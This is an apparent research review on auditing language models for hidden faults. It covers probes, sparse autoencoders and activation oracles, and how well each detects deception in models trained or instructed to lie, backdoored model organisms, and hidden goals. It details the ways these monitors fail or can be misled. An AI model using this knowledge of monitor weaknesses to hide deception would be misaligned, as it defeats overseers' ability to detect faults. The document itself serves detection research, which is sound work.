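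Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If the tests' errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have caught 99%. The second test missed the same patient as the first, so the combined sensitivity was still 90%. Under the same rule, specificity among the 1,299 patients without cancer was 86.4%, compared with the 81.1% expected if errors were independent. Ten cancers are too few to establish the sensitivity, and errors are probably more dependent when one test is repeated than when two different tests are paired.

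A behavioural test and a probe could share errors even though they work differently. Both might react to prompts that merely mention deception, or both might use prompts that the model recognises as a test. They could also miss different models, which would make the pair more useful than the formula predicts. The two hostile models described earlier may be an example, since a deception probe detects only the concealed hostility and a behavioural test should detect only the open kind. Researchers have to run both tests on the same models to find out which pattern is more common. Until they do, it seems right to follow Fanshawe and colleagues' advice for medical tests and repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values for the dependence.

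### Flagging a model if either test is positive, or only if both are

An audit usually ends in a decision, so the auditor needs a rule that turns two results into one verdict. In the invented example with independent errors, the two simplest rules perform like this:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Faulty models flagged (of 1,000) | Sound models flagged (of 19,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
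| Behavioural test alone | 0.70 | 0.95 | 700 | 950 |
| Flag if either is positive | 0.94 | 0.855 | 940 | 2,755 |
| Flag only if both are positive | 0.56 | 0.995 | 560 | 95 |

Neither rule beats the behavioural test on both sensitivity and specificity. Böttcher and colleagues show that this holds generally. The "either" rule is at least as sensitive as each single test but no more specific, and the "both" rule is at least as specific but no more sensitive. Under these rules, a second test reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

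The better rule depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. If missing a faulty model is ten times as bad as flagging a sound one, it makes sense to flag any model whose chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Every row of the first table except the last exceeds that threshold, so the auditor should flag a model if either test is positive. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and only models that test positive on both exceed it. When a miss is about 6.1 to 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to follow the behavioural test and ignore the probe. The probe cannot change the decision in that narrow range, so running it wastes money.

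The "either" rule therefore suits screening, where a positive result leads only to closer examination and a miss could mean releasing a dangerous model. It also suits pairs of tests that look for different forms of a problem. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of separate tests for influenza A and B, where one positive is enough to show that the patient has influenza. The "both" rule suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publicly accusing a developer of hiding a fault. It also suits routine monitoring where faults are so rare that false alarms would otherwise far outnumber real cases.

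But shared false alarms can remove the advantage of the "both" rule. If the probe also flags every behavioural false positive, the rule's specificity drops from 0.995 to 0.95, the same as that of the behavioural test alone, while its sensitivity is still only 0.56. The auditor would do better to discard the probe. The "either" rule's specificity rises from 0.855 to 0.90 because the false alarms overlap.

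Auditors can also run the tests in sequence. HIV programmes typically start with a highly sensitive test and use a highly specific one to confirm the positives, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains. Under the "both" rule, a model that passes the first test needs no second one. Auditors who started with the behavioural test would therefore run the probe on only 1,650 of the 20,000 models and reach the same verdicts as if they had run both tests on every model. But they would never run the probe on the 300 faulty models that behave well in the first test, so this sequence is a poor way to look for hidden goals like the one in the Bird Labs model. HER2 testing instead uses a second test only when the first result is equivocal.

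### How much information the internals hold

For any given input, a model's internals hold at least as much information as the next-token probabilities, because the model computes the probabilities from its final hidden state. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the general principle, called the data processing inequality:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

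I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. X is the hidden state, t is the calculation that turns X into probabilities, and Y is whatever the auditor wants to know, such as whether a reply is a lie. No calculation on X can add information about Y that X lacked.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) applies this reasoning to yes-or-no questions. The model turns its final hidden state into a score for YES and a score for NO, and if it must choose between the two, the difference between the scores determines its answer. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. One small model answered YES to all 1,200 of the paper's logic questions, though the right answer to half was NO, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. The score difference still separated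 them with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe on a middle layer reached 0.964.

An auditor who sees the complete list of probabilities loses much less than one who sees only the answer. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that the list encodes the final hidden state. The model scores token i by multiplying the hidden state h by a set of weights wᵢ, and the logarithms of two tokens' probabilities differ by

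log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each pair of tokens thus gives one linear equation in h. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, so there are normally enough equations to recover h, up to a fixed linear transformation. If a probe on the final hidden state outperforms one on the full probabilities, it must be because the hidden state is easier to read, not because it holds more information. Earlier layers, however, may hold information that the final layer has lost.

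The argument compares internals and outputs for the same inputs, so it does not imply that reading the internals on ten prompts is more informative than reading the replies to ten thousand.

Nor does it guarantee that a probe will make good use of the information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They define usable information relative to a family of readers V, such as all linear probes:

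I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the smallest average error that any reader in the family can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest after seeing X. Processing X can increase the difference between the two. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. A model's later layers may process information in this way, in which case a simple classifier could predict Y more accurately from the output than from an early layer.

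Overfitting can also make a probe do worse. In Xu and colleagues' theory, extra input never hurts the best reader in a family, because that reader can ignore it. But an auditor has to train a reader on limited examples, and a reader with more inputs has more chances to learn accidents of those examples. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on lies that models were instructed to tell, then tested them on lies in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. AUROC was highest when the probe had the text and a summary of the word probabilities, and fell modestly when it also received hidden states. The researchers suggest that the eight numbers in the summary are fairly general, whereas the hidden states let the probe specialise in the lies it was trained on.

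### Errors in the reference standard

The calculations so far assume correct measurements of each test's accuracy, which require a reliable reference standard. When faults are rare, a small error in the reference can greatly distort those measurements. Suppose the reference for the 20,000 invented models wrongly labels 2% of the sound ones as faulty and makes no other mistakes. It then lists 1,380 faulty models instead of 1,000. A perfect test would flag only the real 1,000, so its measured sensitivity would be 72%. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical medical test whose true sensitivity of 98% would appear to be 67.1%.

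Errors in the reference usually make a test look worse than it is, but they can make it look better if the test and the reference make the same mistakes. Villuri and colleagues found something like this when they asked models to write out conclusions and labelled the conclusions correct or incorrect by matching keywords. Probes on the hidden states appeared to predict correctness, but the labels made the probes look more informative than they were. Keyword matching partly depends on how an answer looks, and a simple classifier using ten visible features, such as length and format, did about as well as the probes (AUROC 0.870 against 0.856). When two other language models judged the answers instead, the share labelled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and for one model the visible features beat the probes by 12 to 13 points.

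If no reference standard exists, researchers can still report how often two tests agree. In *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends calling this "agreement" rather than "sensitivity" or "specificity", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

### Retesting only the disagreements

Estimates of a test's accuracy are biased if a third, better test is used to correct the record only where two tests disagree. Retesting those cases does make sense for deciding what to do about a particular patient or model. The FDA guidance illustrates the bias with 220 hypothetical patients, 51 of whom have the disease.

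| New test | Older test | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test detects 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%. Suppose researchers don't know the last two columns and apply the reference standard only to the nine disagreements, where it supports the new test eight times. If they correct the older test's results in those eight cases and assume that the tests were right wherever they agreed, they count 46 patients with the disease, 45 of whom the new test detected. Its sensitivity now appears to be 97.8%. This calculation leaves out the six patients with the disease whom both tests missed.

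This procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it can only make the new test look better. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin to settle the disagreements would raise the apparent agreement. Hawkins and colleagues add that the corrected figure is sometimes closer to the truth, because errors in the older test often make the new one look worse than it is. Researchers who have retested only the disagreements cannot tell whether their corrected figure is closer.

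The effect appears in real studies. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* reports that after the researchers resolved the disagreements, the specificity of a laboratory's own test rose from 88.6% to 93.6%, and the share of its positive results that counted as correct rose from 71.0% to 84.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handles the problem better. Its researchers ran a third test on 86 conflicting results, and it matched the new system in 55. But they changed none of the original results, because they had not run the third test on cases where the first two agreed.

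To fix this, Hawkins and colleagues propose also retesting a random sample of the agreements and weighting the results by how common each combination of results is. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, 800 retests spread evenly over the four combinations measured sensitivity about as precisely as 1,450 tests on specimens chosen without regard to the earlier results.

AI researchers would make the same mistake if they reread transcripts only where a probe and a behavioural grader disagreed, corrected those labels, and then reported the probe's accuracy against the corrected set. To avoid it, they would also have to check cases where the two agreed, which could take a lot of work when faults are rare. In the worked example, 60 of the 16,305 models that pass both tests are faulty, so an auditor would have to examine about 270 of them, on average, to find one.

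## What does a probe inside a language model measure?

The worked example treated a probe as a finished test with known error rates. In practice, the examples that researchers choose for fitting a probe largely determine what it measures. Fitting a linear probe usually takes five steps:

1. Collect examples with known labels, such as honest answers (y = 0) and lies (y = 1).
2. Run the model on each example and record its activation vector h at one layer and one token position. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the start of its answer from there.
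3. Fit a logistic regression to most of the examples. A computer searches for the weights w and the constant b that make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Repeat this at other layers, and keep the layer where the probe does best on held-out examples. A fair estimate of accuracy then needs fresh examples, because the best of many scores is partly luck.
5. Run the probe on control data, such as ordinary honest conversations, and set the cut-off so that it flags only a tolerable share of them, perhaps 2%.

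The logistic regression turns each activation vector into a probability:

p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, fitted probes of this kind to 70% of the rounds of a short game and tested them on the rest. With 1,000 rounds, that is at most 700 examples to fit several thousand weights. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually match any set of labels, including random ones, so its accuracy on the fitting examples means almost nothing.

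Barez and colleagues describe a simpler probe for the model organism that misbehaved when its prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers averaged the activations for "yes" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for "no" answers, and used the difference as the probe's weights. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the two conditions producing activations so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the result is only weak evidence that this direction represents danger.

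### Information in the activations and information the model uses

A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why the model may not be using the property itself. The probe may have detected a correlated feature, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Later layers may also not use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing.

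*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that low accuracy shows only that a linear probe can't extract the property at the chosen layer and position.

To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. In amnesic probing, they remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If removing the direction makes the model worse at a task that should depend on the property, the model was probably using that information. But the removal may also have damaged something else. If performance doesn't change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Steering does the opposite and adds the direction. Any large enough disturbance can change a reply, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of adding random directions of the same size.

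### Controls for what else a probe might detect

Some controls need no intervention in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same kind on meaningless labels. In a test of grammar, for instance, every distinct word gets a random part of speech, which the probe can learn only by memorising. They subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe:

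selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe can score highly and still fail this control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for the colour of an object had top-ten accuracies of at least 82% on all six models tested, but the control probes did at least as well on every model. On one Llama model, the real probe scored 82.4% and the control 88.2%. Probes for a word's category passed on two Gemma models, scoring at least 93% while the controls scored at most 20%.

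However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model.

The control also has to test for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

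A probe can also succeed by picking up surface features of the text. If a classifier that uses only the words does as well as the probe, the auditor has gained nothing by looking inside the model. *Excess Separability*, a paper on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, therefore requires comparing the probe with one trained on random labels and with the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

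Finally, the test examples should differ in kind from the examples used to fit the probe. Jayabahu fitted probes to detect whether a prompt contained an instruction to deceive. When the test examples came from the same rounds of the game as the fitting examples, AUROC was between 0.989 and 1.000. When Jayabahu held back whole rounds and wordings of the instruction together for testing, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95.

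### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can pass a held-out test and still measure the wrong property if two properties coincide in both the fitting and test examples. Jayabahu's game isolates this problem. In each round, the model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, which change every round along with their meanings, so that a probe for the letter cannot be mistaken for a probe for the bit.

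| Secret bit | Prescribed answer to an ally | Prescribed answer to a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

For allies, the prescribed answer is always the same as the secret bit. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed answer probe" trained only on ally rounds therefore have the same labels and are identical, so those rounds cannot show which name is right.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding it for playing the game well. After training, it lied to rivals in every round evaluated. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally rounds had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival rounds, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival rounds together scored 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

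The score of 0.006 is about as far from chance as a score can be. Since the prescribed answer to a rival is always the reverse of the truth, the same scores can be marked against either label:

AUROC for the prescribed answer
= P(a round with bit 0 scores above a round with bit 1)
= 1 − AUROC for the truth

(Ties count as half.) The two AUROCs must therefore add up to one, whatever the model does. The probe that scored 0.006 for truth scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so on rival rounds it detected almost perfectly what the model was supposed to reply. It may equally have been detecting what the model was about to reply, because this model always gave rivals the prescribed answer.

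Reversing the probe's scores would rank the rival rounds correctly, but a probe that was right about allies would then be wrong about them. The probe fitted on both kinds of round needed a direction that works for both. On four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was only 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 would mean the same direction and −1 the reverse.

The other models show that the ally rounds really do leave the question open:

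| Model | Lies to rivals | AUROC, fitted on ally rounds | AUROC, fitted on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

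The last two models gave every rival the same value, which by chance was false about half the time. Their ally probes mostly tracked the truth. In the models where the ally probe pointed the wrong way at the final layer, it had ranked rival rounds perfectly at some earlier layer.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare a model under different prompts or at different stages of training, and fit a new probe each time. Jayabahu found that refitting can create differences that a single probe doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, played a simpler version of the game under 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. For 14 of the wordings, probes refitted on each wording's ally rounds had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival rounds. A single probe, fitted on the remaining wording and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

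The gap was largest for one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rounds. Both had classified the held-out ally rounds perfectly, so the usual check gave no reason to prefer either. The model's behaviour does not explain the low score, because under another wording the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% against 80.5%) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

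Frozen probes sometimes do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu applied a probe from the original game to a version where the model had to work out the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of result.

### How far the result goes

The game is much simpler than a real audit. The model answers with a single token, and its instructions state the secret bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. The probe fitted on both kinds of round also had 700 examples, while the ally probe had about 350. Jayabahu didn't repeat the comparison with equal numbers, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. I doubt more ally rounds would fix the problem, though, because they would have the same ambiguous labels.

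Jayabahu addresses the worry about copying with a version in which the model must infer the bit. For example, the instructions might give the lengths of two queues and define the bit by which is longer. A probe could detect a stated bit by layer 4, but probe accuracy on an inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers, which suggests that the model had to compute the bit first. However, no model that Jayabahu tested on this version reliably deceived rivals, so the most striking result still depends on the version that states the bit in the prompt.

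Steering gave no sign that the better truth probe had found what drives the answers. Adding its direction to the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that was only instructed to deceive, the same kind of direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on rival rounds where the bit was 1. The ally probe measured the truth less well, but its direction had more influence on those answers, moving the share between 16% and 93%.

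Jayabahu does not claim that this ambiguity explains the low scores that other studies have reported for truth probes. But a popular way of building deception probes has a related weakness. Researchers instruct a model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others, and use the instruction as the label. The probe then learns "this prompt asks for a lie", which differs from "this answer is a lie" whenever the model disobeys. If the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, the two labels agree in this share of the relevant cases:

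γ = ½ [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

For one Llama model, the rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. For Gemma-2-9B, they were 0% and 100%, so the labels never differed, and no test on those examples could tell them apart. If the labels agreed 95% of the time, a researcher would need about 500 cases to find 25 where they differed.

### What sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they avoid the problem of ambiguous ones, but their features and the names people give those features need their own checks.

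Researchers usually score an autoencoder on how well it rebuilds activations, how well a language model can predict from a feature's description which passages activate it, how well single features pick out known concepts, and whether editing features changes one fact without disturbing others. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two set-ups, each of the four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

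They then trained autoencoders on real models while holding parts of them at or near random values. These scored almost as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because the strongest restricted version could still learn by turning each feature up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. With the directions fixed, the variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests such scores similarly, using three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one.

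A feature can also be misnamed because it responds to a few words rather than to the concept it is named after. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active during reasoning, then inserted a few of the tokens associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of these features still activated.

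An audit for deception can miss lies if it relies on automatically generated labels for a model's features. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested 38 models in a game that rewarded lying, and all of them lied about their identity. In the models whose features the researchers could examine, the features with labels about deception seldom activated during the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying. In a separate insider-trading test, the unlabelled features taken together did separate deceptive from honest behaviour, so the features contained information about deception that the labels failed to identify.

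An autoencoder's features seem to add little when used as inputs to a labelled probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that they gave no clear improvement over raw activations for detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B, though they helped some probes in one setting. An autoencoder's main advantage is therefore that it can suggest what to look for, but someone still has to test each suggestion.

### Tools that describe activations in words

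Newer tools use a language model to turn activations into text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which needs no question. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding.

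These descriptions can lead auditors to causes they would not have guessed. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared. This prompted the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. Because these examples are independent evidence, they support the explanation much more strongly than the plausibility of the descriptions does.

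Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions by steering. They asked Claude for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then edited the description of one activation, changing "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered with the difference. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

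A fluent description may still contain many invented claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four of the released autoencoders and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. These figures may overstate the error, because the judge compared claims with the text and not with the model's computation, so a correct claim about an unstated inference could count as unsupported. The descriptions were still useful. A language model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

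More training may not fix this. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the autoencoders got better at rebuilding activations, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful rebuilding shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description can contain enough too. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports their argument. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself with false claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

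A description can also be accurate without revealing anything about the model's internals. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier tools on standard questions, such as which currency a country uses. The better tool averaged 64% on Llama 3.1 8B, and so did the same model when given only the original text. When they taught a model facts about invented people, which the describing model could get only from the activations, both tools scored zero. When they taught the facts to the describing model instead, it stated some of them while describing the activations of a model that had never learned them.

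Another problem with activation oracles is that a question can suggest its own answer. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle identified two of three factual errors in a reply, but asking the original model about its statements worked about as well. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list invented and vague answers among the current problems, and their improved training made only a marginal difference to what the oracles could do. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a concept does not show that the concept is absent.

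Auditors can at least estimate how far to trust an answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) used models that each had a secret word trained into them, so other researchers could check them. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best guide to confidence. For natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to broad themes than to details, and more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

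### When a probe reading counts as evidence of deception

A deception probe needs testing on cases where lying occurs without the things that usually accompany it, or where those things occur without lying. The Bird Labs test did this only in part. A classifier that detected only an active hidden goal could have produced the same results, because the goal was present in every lie and absent from every honest answer. Testing on cases where the model truthfully admits to having the goal would show whether the probe detects lying or the goal.

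The probe should also beat a text-only classifier on kinds of lie that were absent from the probe's fitting examples, since probes often lose accuracy on new kinds. The auditor should fix the probe's weights and cut-off before examining the model, using honest conversations that resemble the audit. Otherwise a high score may reflect an unusual topic or a new prompt format.

The auditor may also need a causal test, depending on the claim. A probe that reliably flags lies is useful for choosing which transcripts to investigate, even if the model doesn't use the direction it measures. To claim that a model lied because of what the probe detected, the auditor must intervene on that direction and compare the effect with that of intervening on random directions. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage but advise against judging a model's safety from probe results.

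Deception in the ordinary sense also involves knowing that an answer is false and intending to mislead. Jayabahu's labels record the true bit and the prescribed answer, and neither measures intent. For an auditor, the hardest part is probably getting labelled lies, because a model that nobody has caught lying provides none. Model organisms can supply them, but the auditor then has to show that a probe fitted on planted lies also works on unplanted ones.

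## Does looking inside a model make audits more accurate?

Planted faults also let researchers audit the same model with and without internal measurements and check both verdicts against a known answer. Several groups did this in 2026. Internal measurements helped most when the auditor had a specific reply to judge and labelled examples of the fault to learn from. They helped much less, and sometimes made the audit worse, when the auditor had to find out what the fault was.

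### How access trades against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied three things an auditor might have: access to the model, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power, which they measured by the number of parameters in the auditor's probe. The probe is a small neural network that turns whatever the auditor can see into a verdict. They trained it 64 times for each combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time. Some of their charts show only the run that did best on the test data, so those scores are a little higher than an auditor should expect.

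The first task was to measure unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data about two groups and had the probe estimate each classifier's fairness gap:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the outputs define the gap, and the auditor's main difficulty is having too few outputs to average.

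The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who receives one query and reports the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute query so that the classifier's prediction flipped while its confidence stayed about the same. The probe was given one query and one reported response, from a classifier that wasn't used in its training. When the response contained only the prediction, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data and computing power it had, since a "yes" alone doesn't show which input produced it. Including the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, plausibly because it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost.

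These classifiers have three hidden layers and fewer than 1,000 parameters, so the exact gains may not carry over to language models. The test also assumes that the developer provides genuine internals from the substituted query. A developer willing to lie about the response might fake those too, although Goyal and colleagues argue that several consistent layers are harder to fake than one answer.

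The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives average AUROCs; the top-left figure is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

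| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe therefore did slightly better with 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's hidden layers than with 3,000 transcripts and no such access. That layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of access also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma.

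The text-only score is a weak baseline, however. The probe received only a compressed count of the text's word pieces, without their order, and had no world knowledge to draw on. Most of these lies are wrong answers to factual questions, so a capable language model that checked the facts would probably catch many of them from the text. The probe also received only an eight-number summary of the word probabilities. Nazir and colleagues proved that the complete list of probabilities encodes the final hidden state, so an auditor with that list might get much of the 0.13 without access to hidden layers.

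### Lies of a new kind

The high scores also depended on testing the probes on the kind of lie they were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on three other kinds, average AUROC with all the data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind, a model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

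On Llama, the drop ranged from 0.18 for false self-descriptions to 0.49 for changed answers, where the probe did no better than chance. The instructions in the self-description test can tell the model to lie, as the training instructions did, so the probes may have partly learned to detect an order to lie. Jayabahu identified this weakness in this kind of training data.

Giving the probes more hidden layers or more transcripts sometimes made this worse. For changed answers, the probes did best without any hidden layers. More transcripts lowered the scores on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average at every level of hidden-layer access, with the decline starting after about 560 transcripts. Scores on familiar lies kept rising, so an auditor who checked the probe only on those would have missed the decline.

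Each level of access in this study included everything below it, so the study compared outputs with outputs plus internals and never tested internals alone. It therefore cannot show whether the internals made the outputs redundant or whether each revealed lies that the other missed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does make the three-way comparison, for classifiers that stop people from extracting harmful answers from a chatbot. It combines a probe's score with a text classifier's score:

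combined score = α × probe score + (1 − α) × text score

Combining the probe with a text classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers attribute the difference to the probe's predictions complementing those of a text classifier. As described earlier, a second test is most useful if its errors are independent of the first one's. The researchers chose α to give the best result on the test set, which exaggerates the benefit of every combination but should not unfairly favour the one with the probe.

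### Lies that training has instilled

A probe can pick up an instruction to lie in a model's input, but a model with a hidden goal from training has no such instruction. *Did you lie?* compares detectors on both kinds of model. One probe, from earlier work by the organisation Apollo, read activations across the whole reply, and another read them at the model's answer to the question "did you lie?". A third detector used only the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" in response to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance.

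| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe could still partly separate trained lies from honest answers using the models' activations, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, and that threshold was wrong for these models.

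A fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only the lies in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

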